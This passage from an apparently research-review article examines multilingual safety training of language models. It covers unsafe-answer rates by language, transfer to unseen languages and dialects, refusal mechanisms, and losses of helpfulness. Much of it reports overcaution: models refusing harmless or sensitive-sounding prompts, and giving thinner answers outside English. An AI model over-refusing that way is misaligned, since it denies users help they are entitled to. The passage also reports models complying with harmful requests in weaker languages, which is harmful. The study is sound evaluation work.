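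Apertus's gap also narrowed on both measures. Llama's gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 1.8, but the ratio rose from 1.6 to 10. The final ratio is very imprecise because Llama's final English rate of 0.2% has a confidence interval from 0% to 0.5%. Llama's figures therefore support little beyond a narrower gap in points.

The safety gains also appeared when Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge 5,000 answers from Llama and Apertus. Both found that unsafe answers fell by 6.5 to 17 points after training. They agreed only moderately with the main judge about which answers were unsafe, mostly because the main judge was stricter and also counted partly compliant answers. Their results were less consistent on the gap between English and translation. For the released Apertus model, one of them found slightly fewer unsafe answers in translation than in English, while the main judge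 had found more.

### What the training did to harmless prompts

Olmo's improvement came with a large rise in over-refusal after SFT, nearly all of it outside English. DPO brought the average over-refusal rate down only to 19.8%. Llama's rate ended close to where it started, and Apertus's ended below its starting point.

Some of these refusals may be justified, because the safety specialists who checked a sample of the prompts accepted only 65% of the "benign" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. In 300 judgements on benign labels, they rejected the label 57 times and were unsure or skipped the question another 47 times. The sample was small, with one or two people for each of 11 languages, none of them African.

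Doubtful labels probably don't fully explain Olmo's broad refusals. After training, Llama and Apertus gave unsafe answers less often than Olmo on the same prompts, and they refused only 5% to 6% of the supposedly harmless ones. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a model can give safer answers in other languages without refusing broadly.

Neuwinger and colleagues included tens of thousands of harmless prompts in their SFT data, but over-refusal still rose in all three models at that stage, so adding helpful examples was not enough by itself. DPO, which directly compared a helpful answer with a refusal of the same prompt, did help.

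### Languages absent from the training

Sixteen languages, ranging from Catalan and Urdu to Welsh and Zulu, appear only in the test. The next table compares their unsafe-answer rates, in per cent, with those of the 43 non-English languages in the training. All rates are for translated prompts and the models after both stages.

| Model | Seen languages, before | Seen languages, after | Unseen languages, before | Unseen languages, after |
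|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |

Llama's rate fell by about 87% in both the languages seen in training and the unseen ones. In Olmo and Apertus, it fell by almost 90% in the seen languages and slightly less than 80% in the unseen ones. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to refuse in a language without training on safety examples in that language.

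A few languages differ sharply from the averages. In Apertus, the rate for Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and the rate for Hausa from 11.1% to 6.9%. The other 14 unseen languages ended at 1.4% on average, close to the 1.1% for seen languages. Zulu and Hausa therefore account for most of Apertus's remaining gap between seen and unseen languages.

Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Perhaps the released model wrote Amharic too badly to give useful answers, and the training made its harmful answers more coherent. The worst-group rate improved much less than the average did. It fell from 38.6%, in Korean, to 23.1%, in Amharic, while the average for all languages after training was 2.9%.

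Every MSafeTemp run trained on all 44 languages, and there was no English-only run for comparison. Training on these languages also improved the model in others, but we can't tell whether all 44 were needed or ten well-chosen ones would have done as well.

### Translated and localised prompts

Translating a prompt changes its language but usually keeps its cultural setting. A request about an American extremist group is still about that group after translation into Bulgarian. MSafeTemp's localised prompts use local references instead, so they test whether a model detects harm in another cultural setting.

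Localised versions of the HarmBench prompts produced significantly fewer unsafe answers than translated versions in five of the seven leading open models tested, although one might expect them to be more dangerous because they are less familiar. In Apertus 70B, for example, 5.9% of answers to localised prompts were unsafe, compared with 13.1% for translated ones. Only Apertus 8B gave significantly more unsafe answers to localised prompts, 12.4% compared with 10.1%.

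Localising a prompt also changed its wording, since the generator could rephrase the sentence around the new reference. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in 12 languages with the wording fixed, and the rates of unsafe answers were similar. Apertus 8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of prompts with generic references and 13.1% of those with local ones. Olmo 3.1 32B gave them to 14.0% and 13.3%, respectively.

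However, the two kinds of prompt often exposed different failures. Of the harmful requests that succeeded in at least one version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. Of those that succeeded in just one, about 45% succeeded in the version with local references. A developer who tested only translated prompts would have missed these.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that translation cannot expose such failures. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because even small changes to a generic prompt often change the result. On their other test set, they found that trying only one filling per template would miss about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. Two sets of generic prompts would therefore also give somewhat different results. Comparing two such sets would show how much of the difference between generic and localized prompts comes from the local references rather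 than from different wording.

Training also reduced failures on localised prompts. Apertus's unsafe-answer rate on them fell to 0.1% in both seen and unseen languages, and Llama's fell to 0.7% in seen languages and 1.3% in unseen ones. The training data included localised prompts, so this isn't transfer from translated prompts to localised ones. But most of the local references in the unseen languages weren't in the training data, which makes the result in those languages more impressive.

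### When the language gap narrows

Larger models do not consistently have narrower gaps. How a developer trained a model seems to matter more than its size. Meta's released Llama 3.1 70B had a much smaller gap on RefusEU than the 8B version, but in Apertus the 70B model had the larger gap. Both Apertus models gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the original English HarmBench prompts, but in translation the rate was 10.1% for the 8B model and 13.0% for the 70B model. Li and colleagues found smaller improvements in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than in smaller ones, but they had also changed less than 2% of the larger models' parameters. Qwen3.5 27B, a recent Chinese model, had hardly any gap, with rates of 0.5% in the original English and 0.4% in translation.

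Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model separately on each language, which makes the effect of related languages easier to study. Every run used the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some combinations of training and test languages.

| Trained on | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Czech | Slovak | Latvian |
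|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.43 | 2.86 | 2.41 | 3.63 | 6.16 |
| French | 1.14 | 1.14 | 13.36 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 7.30 |
| Portuguese | 5.29 | 2.07 | 13.90 | 7.81 | 23.71 | 26.07 |
| Polish | 12.00 | 4.71 | 7.21 | 5.60 | 8.51 | 19.64 |
| Czech | 10.50 | 5.14 | 15.50 | 1.24 | 6.10 | 18.82 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 26.07 | 18.07 | 23.89 | 18.39 | 8.07 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues see better transfer between related languages, such as Portuguese and Spanish or Polish and Czech. Those pairs fit this pattern, but other related languages do not. Training in Portuguese or French left a high rate in Italian, although all three descend from Latin. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest living relative, but training in Latvian still left Lithuanian at 18.04%, not far below its average of 22% across the other languages. Training in English gave a lower rate in Spanish than training in Portuguese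 did.

The direction of transfer made a bigger difference. English training cut the Latvian rate from 54% to 6%, but Latvian training cut the English rate only from 75% to 35%. One likely reason is that the model knows English much better, so English examples teach it more about which requests to refuse.

Language switching also makes this table harder to interpret. After French training, the model answered only 13.4% of Czech prompts in Czech and 7.6% of Slovak prompts in Slovak, but 85.9% of Italian prompts in Italian. Its low rates of unsafe answers in Czech and Slovak may be due in large part to this switching. But a model trained on Lithuanian gave unsafe answers to 20.32% of Polish prompts even though it answered only 5.4% of them in Polish, so switching languages does not by itself make answers safe.

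MSafeTemp's unseen languages help separate the effect of having a related language in the training data from the effect of how well a model already knows the language. Basque has no known relatives, but its unsafe-answer rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% for Apertus and from 29.2% to 1.5% for Llama. Zulu is related to Swahili, which was in the training data, but after training it was the worst language for both models. These are only a few languages, but the results suggest that a relative in the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety training to carry over. Poor prior knowledge of a language may be the larger obstacle.

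The best-supported way to narrow the gap is to train on a broad mix of languages that includes the model's weakest ones. This worked for the 70B Llama and, on average, for all three models trained on MSafeTemp. English-only training can also bring large gains in other languages, but the 70B results show that it can leave some far behind. Olmo's Amharic result shows that including a language in training doesn't guarantee good results in it, so developers need to test each language separately, with both harmful and harmless prompts.

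## What decides whether a gain reaches unseen subgroups

Safety training in 44 languages, which included neither Basque nor Zulu, made Apertus much safer in Basque but only a little safer in Zulu. Brito and colleagues improved protection for Native Americans without any training examples about them. To predict which unseen subgroups will benefit, we need some idea of what a model learns when it learns to refuse.

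### Two hypotheses

On the single-concept hypothesis, the model has a general notion of harm that any input can trigger. It would refuse both a request to defame a neighbour and a request to poison one because both match this notion, whether they are written in Portuguese or English. On the many-cues hypothesis, the model has instead learned many separate associations between features of prompts and refusal. A slur, the word "bomb" and the tone of a typical test prompt might each make a refusal more likely.

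If the single-concept hypothesis is right, training on some subgroups should help an unseen subgroup almost as much as the trained ones, as long as the model understands its prompts. The model should also keep answering benign twins, which don't match the concept of harm. If the many-cues hypothesis is right, an unseen subgroup should improve only to the extent that its prompts share cues with the training data. Training in Portuguese might help in Spanish, where many words look similar, but it should help little in Amharic, which has its own script. The model would also refuse many benign twins, since they contain the same cues as harmful prompts.

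Behaviour alone rarely shows which of the two hypotheses is right. The Native American prompts shared their settings and adversarial styles with the training data, so either hypothesis can explain the gain. The small gain in Zulu doesn't settle the question either, because Apertus may understand Zulu poorly.

A little calculus makes the difference more exact. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing the target answers. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on safety examples from subgroups A and B. The gradient $\nabla L_A$ is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise $L_A$ fastest, so training on A moves the weights the opposite way. After one small step of size $\eta$, B's loss has changed by about

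$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B$$

B improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, and stays the same if they are perpendicular. The single-concept hypothesis predicts similar gradients for all subgroups that the model understands, while the many-cues hypothesis predicts them only for subgroups that share cues. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show that including examples from B in the training adds the term $-\eta\alpha\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on those examples. This term is never positive, so for small steps B's examples always help B, whereas A's examples help only if the gradients point in similar directions.

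### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Studies of models' internal representations give some support to the single-concept hypothesis. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal depends on largely the same internal representation in all the languages in which a model reliably refuses. Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Belarusian shares this representation strongly, but Bashkir and Tajik share it weakly. The model complied with about nine in ten harmful requests in those two languages.

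Miao and colleagues looked for safety pathways, which are chains of neurons in successive layers that activate together when a model refuses a harmful request. They found a small overlap between the English pathways and those of nine other languages. Models tended to be safer to begin with in languages with more overlap. Interfering with the shared pathways made models much less safe in the other languages, while interfering with the same number of random ones had little effect.

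They then trained only the weights in the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model. One version used English examples alone, and another added translations. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model | Test | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 3.80 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
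| Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 12.32 | 3.87 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-x | 22.79 | 5.88 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 15.17 | 23.39 | 8.29 |

In Gemma, English examples alone produced 84% of the full gain on MultiJail and 73% on AdvBench-x. Including English itself in the averages inflates these figures slightly. The single-concept hypothesis predicts roughly this result.

For Qwen, by contrast, English examples alone did not improve safety on MultiJail, but adding translations did. Qwen's two starting rates look swapped, because elsewhere in the paper it does much worse on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x, but the conclusion holds whichever rate is correct, since both are below 23.39%. Miao and colleagues conclude that English data contains useful safety knowledge that doesn't reliably transfer to other languages without examples in those languages. The translations also enlarged the training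 set, so some of their benefit may come from its size.

In another experiment, Gemma was trained with one language left out at a time, then tested on that language. Across the five languages left out, the average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. It fell from 13.65% to 2.86% for Nepali, but only from 13.02% to 7.30% for Bengali. Small differences between languages deserve little weight, because the paper's main comparison lists Bengali's starting rate as 20.32%, not 13.02%, for the same untrained model on the same test.

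It is also unclear how much it matters to train the shared pathways in particular. When Miao and colleagues instead trained a random set of pathways of the same size, Gemma and Qwen improved very little on MultiJail. But Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 31.91% to 8.96%, not far from the 4.97% it reached with the English safety pathways. So in Llama, most of the improvement came from the data rather than from the choice of which weights to train.

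### Four African languages

The strongest evidence against a universal mechanism comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with a literal translation and a culturally localised version of each. They then measured the average difference between a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless English prompts, and how much of that difference reappeared in each African language.

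In 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 27%. For literal translations, the figure was slightly negative in six combinations, so harmful prompts moved the model's internal state away from refusal.

Within each model, by contrast, the literal and localised prompts had almost the same effect, with similarities between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means identical). Oppong and colleagues infer that the models represent what the prompts mean, but that this information doesn't reach whatever produces refusals.

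That inference is shaky because they measured both effects against the same harmless text in each language, so any difference between this text and the harmful prompts would make the two effects look alike. The kind of source for the harmless text also varied by language. In Twi, for example, it was a collection of translated sentences, while in English it was a set of prompts. Some of the missing signal may therefore reflect a difference between datasets.

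The models also often failed to understand the prompts. Qwen2.5 answered some Twi prompts in French and guessed that they were in Wolof. The paper's main example of a model understanding a prompt but not refusing it is a pair of Swahili answers from Mistral. According to the notes beside those answers, however, Mistral failed to understand one version of the prompt and had limited understanding of the other. If a model doesn't understand a prompt, its failure to refuse isn't evidence about whether it has a general notion of harm.

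### Can both be right?

A model can use the same mechanism to detect harmful prompts in two languages even if the signal is much weaker in one of them. For example, a model might score each prompt for harmfulness and refuse everything above 5. Suppose harmless prompts score about 0 in both languages, while harmful prompts score about 10 in English and about 1 in the other language. The model would refuse nothing in the other language, but if scores there varied very little, they would still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

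Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report a similar result in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. They derived a harmfulness score from the models' internal states in high-resource languages and applied it to the low-resource ones. They judged the score by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted down, away from the range associated with refusal.

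So the models seemed to recognise the harm but fail to act on it, though recognition looks much easier when the harmless prompts are obviously harmless. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's internal states for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. They did this once with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, and once with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages.

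| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With look-alike prompts, the classifier was barely better than guessing in Amharic. Results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. Balani and Panda conclude that tests with easy harmless prompts can't establish that a model's concept of harm carries over to other languages, because the classifier may rely on surface features such as the style of a typical harmful request.

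Poor translation could produce the same pattern, so the prompts were translated back into English as a check. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts survived this about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The check could still miss mistranslated double meanings, which XSTest depends on. For example, a translator might render "kill" in "kill a Python process" with a word that applies only to living things, and translating the sentence back would restore "kill" and hide the mistake. Native speakers would need to check the prompts before we could rely much on the size of the fall.

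In English-language research, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When a model answered a harmful request instead of refusing it, its internal state at the end of the request usually still resembled its state for harmful requests that it refused. The representation of harmfulness varied more between risk categories than the representation of refusal did.

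The evidence as a whole favours a mixture of the two hypotheses. Models seem to have something like one refusal response, but their recognition of harm varies with the kind of harm and works less well in some languages. Training can strengthen the shared response, but how much an unseen subgroup benefits depends on how well the model can already tell that subgroup's harmful prompts from its harmless ones. That would explain why MSafeTemp's training carried over to most unseen languages but left Zulu and Hausa behind. It would also explain why Brito and colleagues found very uneven protection between groups and then a large gain for Native Americans, who were absent from training, since hatred of them written in English is presumably easy for a model to recognise. None of these studies looked inside a model for differences between target groups, so for groups of people this explanation remains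 a guess.

### Training for the worst-off group

Perhaps a different training objective could produce gains for everyone without relying on transfer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

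$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$, and the $q_g$ are non-negative numbers that add up to one. For any given model, the sum is largest when $q_g$ is 1 for the group with the highest loss and 0 for the others. With losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the maximum is 0.9. The formula therefore amounts to minimising $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains.

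The objective's guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups used in training. If training brings every group's loss down to 0.3 or less, any population made up of those groups, in whatever proportions, also has an average loss of at most 0.3. A language outside those groups is not a mixture of them and has no term in the formula, so its loss could be anything.

A subgroup hidden inside a named group is only slightly better off. If it supplies a share $s$ of the group's examples and the group's average loss is $L_g$, the subgroup's average loss is at most $L_g/s$, since losses can't be negative. For example, if a filter misclassifies 5% of English prompts, and 10% of those prompts are in a particular dialect, it could misclassify half of the dialect prompts.

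The guarantee also concerns performance on the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* warns that a large network can do well on every group in training and still do badly on new examples from the worst group, unless training limits how closely the network can fit the data.

Someone also has to choose the groups, which need not be groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty. Training this way would give a model some protection against failing on hard problems, but would not particularly protect it against failing in a given language, such as Hausa.

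### A filter that had never seen dialect

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared GroupDRO with simpler remedies on a text filter that blocks prompts to image generators if they seem harmful. A language model rewrote each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other varieties: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English.

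Existing filters treated the varieties of English unequally. One blocked 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation system caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English. In most of the cases with large gaps, random typos had much smaller effects than dialect, even when there were enough typos to change the text's internal representation about as much. The filters were therefore probably reacting to dialect features and not just to unfamiliar text.

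Kim and colleagues then trained their own filter from DistilBERT, a small language model. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the share in standard English. For GroupDRO, they defined 12 groups by splitting the prompts in each variety into harmful and harmless. Their version of GroupDRO draws equally from all groups in each training batch and replaces the average loss with the worst group's loss. To separate these effects, they added a version with balanced sampling and the average loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

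| Standard English in the data | Training method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 95.04 | 68.17 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.72 | 84.58 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.70 | 90.79 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.73 | 91.50 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95 | 99.54 |
| One-sixth (equal shares) | Ordinary | 100.00 | 99.95 |

When the filter was trained only on standard English, its mean accuracy was 95.0%, but its accuracy for the worst group was 68.2%. Replacing 1% of the training data with dialect prompts removed nearly the whole gap. That was about 40 of roughly 4,150 prompts, spread over five dialects.

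At 99.5% standard English, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points, and the worst-group loss added only 0.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that exposure to the dialects matters more than the objective. The results favor this conclusion, but with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points and ten runs per method, chance could easily produce a 6-point difference. The improvement from 68.2% to 99.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

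The experiment shows that including a little of a dialect in the training data helps with that dialect, but it doesn't show that training on four dialects helps with a fifth, because every mixed training set included all five. Only the filter trained on standard English was tested on dialects missing from its training data. It caught harmful prompts as often in dialect as in standard English, but it blocked many more harmless prompts in dialect.

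One possible reason is that the harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests, while the harmless ones began as captions of everyday photographs. A filter could do very well by passing anything that reads like a tidy caption and blocking the rest, but it would then block harmless captions rewritten in dialect because they no longer look tidy. This would be a case of the many-cues hypothesis and of the problem Balani and Panda found with easy harmless prompts.

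The amounts measured on DistilBERT almost certainly don't carry over to chat models. DistilBERT chooses between two labels, whereas a chat model has to recognise a harmful request and then write a suitable answer. A chat model has also read far more dialect before its safety training begins, which might make transfer easier. The worst-group loss is harder to use well in a chat model, since a group with a low loss can still receive harmful answers. The dialect prompts were also machine-written, and no native speakers checked them.

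It is easier to believe the more general lesson that a good average can hide a badly served group and that some data from that group may fix the problem. This agrees with the RefusEU results, in which the 70B Llama model became much safer in low-resource languages when its training included them.

### Whether the gain lasts

Developers often train a model further after its safety training to make it better at some task. This can undo safety training even if the new data is harmless, and it doesn't affect all subgroups equally.

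Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a general one, such as answering school science questions. In one safety task, the model had to say whether a statement about a group of people was toxic. For each group $g$, they compared accuracy straight after the safety training with accuracy after the later training:

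$$F_g=\text{acc}_g^{\text{before}}-\text{acc}_g^{\text{after}}$$

Biased forgetting for a group $g$ is $F_g-F$, where $F_g$ is the forgetting on that group and $F$ is the forgetting over the whole task. If accuracy falls by 7 points overall and by 12 points on statements about Muslims, the biased forgetting for Muslims is 5 points.

Training on science questions reduced overall accuracy on the toxicity task by 6.9 points, and training on a set of yes-or-no questions reduced it by 38.1, to little better than guessing. Statements about Muslims were affected most after each of the three general tasks, and the largest biased forgetting for any group was 10.1 points. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the tasks, which chance would not explain, although some group would come out worst even if the differences were pure chance.

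Ung and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends partly on how sharply the loss rises around the weights that the safety training found. If that training has nearly converged and later training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the safety task rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and $\rho$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Training on two of the three safety tasks ended at points with higher curvature than training on the general tasks. The formula also suggests keeping later changes to the weights small. A lower learning rate in the second stage did reduce forgetting, as did returning to a small part of the safety data afterwards. The curvature measurements cover whole tasks, not individual groups, so they don't explain why Muslims fared worst. Labelling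 statements as toxic is also a different skill from refusing to write them.

In a newer study, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with harmful requests directly. They used a language model to generate 1,000 harmless English examples and translate them into eight languages, then fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They tested each model on 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language used for fine-tuning.

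The effects differed greatly between models. Training on Portuguese examples raised Gemma 3 1B's unsafe-answer rate from 30.2% to 72.0% in English and from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese. Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after the same training. But its unsafe-answer rate in English generally fell after training in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English would have thought the model had become safer.

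In Llama 3.2 1B, training on Hindi examples had the opposite effect, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 34.5% to 50.5% in English and lowering it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. With gentler training, the Hindi rate rose slightly instead. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately chose strong training settings, but unsafe answers also became more common in both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B under gentler settings. The main experiment used only models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be more stable.

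The opposite changes in safety between English and Portuguese, and between English and Hindi, are easier to explain if a model's recognition of harm can change separately in each language. If refusals in every language depended on only one mechanism, damage to it should make the model less safe in all of them. Neither study on forgetting tested whether a subgroup that became safer through transfer loses its protection sooner than one with its own training examples. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the MSafeTemp models on harmless data and checking whether safety declines faster in the 16 unseen languages than in the other 44.

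## When safety evens out but helpfulness does not

Training that makes a model as safe for one subgroup as for the others can also make it less useful to that subgroup. The invented figures below show a model before and after training that makes unsafe answers equally common for subgroups A and B. The harmless requests sound sensitive, like the benign twins.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
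| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 14% before, 5% after | 46% before, 5% after |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% before, 9% after | 3% before, 36% after |

The gap in unsafe answers closes completely, but a 27-point gap in over-refusal opens. A benchmark of harmful requests covers only the first row.

These figures come from a simple model of refusal. Suppose every prompt gets a harm score, and the model refuses prompts that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful prompts have the same spread but average 3 in A and only 2 in B, because the model recognises harm less well in B. Call this average $d$. If the developer lowers the threshold in each subgroup until only 5% of harmful requests get through, the share of harmless requests refused is

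$$\Phi(1.645-d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This gives 9% for A and 36% for B. If the training had instead improved recognition in B, raising its $d$ to 3, B would have ended with the same figures as A in both rows.

Safety may even out across languages while helpfulness does not. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that models often separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. When Aziz and colleagues made models refuse more harmful requests in low-resource languages, the models also began to refuse some harmless requests, typically those already near the boundary.

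### Measuring what safety training costs

If a model gives poor answers in Thai, the cause may be its safety training or simply its weak Thai. To separate the two, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions of the same models whose refusals other people had removed. Both versions answered the same harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, and a judge decided which answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language $L$ is the probability that the judge prefers the version without safeguards, $U$, to the safety-trained version, $S$:

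$$\text{Cost}_L=P(U\succ S\mid L)$$

At 50%, the judge finds the two versions equally helpful. Below 50%, it prefers the safety-trained version on balance.

The prompts came from XSTest and from two parts of OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal benchmark. One part, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each source and used GPT-4o to translate them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It could rate one answer slightly or significantly better, so the reported difference is an average score rather than a count of wins.

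Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, each judged about 100 of the same pairs. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.63 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. When neither the speaker nor the model called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. This is reasonable support for the judge in those three languages, but people did not check its judgments in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

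The table compares English with the average of the other five languages. The unsafe-answer rates are for the safety-trained versions on MultiJail.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, other languages | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 18% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 13.1% | 50% | 51% |
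| Qwen3 32B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 57% | 47% |

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 show the same pattern as the invented example. Without safeguards, both models answered most harmful requests unsafely in every language. With safeguards, unsafe answers were rare in all six languages, but the Safety Cost was higher outside English than in English, by 19 points for Gemma 3 and 11 points for Qwen2.5.

The word "cost" can mislead here, because all these averages for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are below 50%. This means the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. Part of that version's advantage may come from damage caused by removing the refusals, since Gemma 3 also lost almost 4 points on a set of general tests.

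If such damage differed between languages, it could create a false gap. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that were unlikely to trigger any safeguard. The extra loss of helpfulness outside English fell from 19 points to 6 in Gemma 3, and from 11 to about zero in Qwen2.5, so most of the gap seems to depend on sensitive-sounding prompts. Chinese in Qwen2.5 is an exception, with an extra loss of about 6 points on sensitive prompts and 7 on ordinary ones.

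### Thinner answers

Refusals explain less than half of the gap in helpfulness. The next table compares the extra Safety Cost outside English with the extra refusals that the safeguards added there, for each set of prompts. Both are in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures for each language.

| Model | Prompts | Extra Safety Cost | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | XSTest | 14.3 | 1.0 |
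| | OR-Bench | 19.7 | 5.8 |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | XSTest | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| | OR-Bench | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | 14.2 | 10.8 |

An extra refusal can at most turn a certain win into a certain loss. Even if every extra refusal did this, refusals would account for only 9 of Gemma 3's 19 points and 5 of Qwen2.5's 11. The rest must come from prompts that the safety-trained version answered, but less well.

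When both versions of a model had answered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for preferring one answer. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer had more usable detail or covered more of the topic. In one example, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test a security camera, but the safety-trained version left out checks of the camera's movement and its connection to an alarm. The reasons show how the answers differed in quality, but they don't explain why the loss in helpfulness was larger outside English, because the mix of reasons was similar in every language.

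When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the extra loss in helpfulness was still 13 points in Gemma 3 and 8 in Qwen2.5, so the judge's possible preference for longer answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Other studies suggest that counting refusals can miss gaps in helpfulness. *TukaBench* (2026) found no clear difference between English and African languages in how often models refused harmless prompts, but the models gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages. That may reflect weak language skills more than safety training. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2.0% of medical questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. With so few refusals, any remaining gap in helpfulness would have to be in the quality of the answers.

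### When a low cost is bad news

In Qwen3 the order reverses, and English has the highest Safety Cost. The lower scores in other languages could be good for their speakers, but they could also reflect missing safeguards. A model with no working safeguards in a language would refuse nothing there, so its two versions would behave alike and its Safety Cost would be about 50%, however dangerous its answers to harmful requests. A low over-refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way. Only the results on harmful requests can distinguish a model that correctly answers harmless prompts from one that answers everything.

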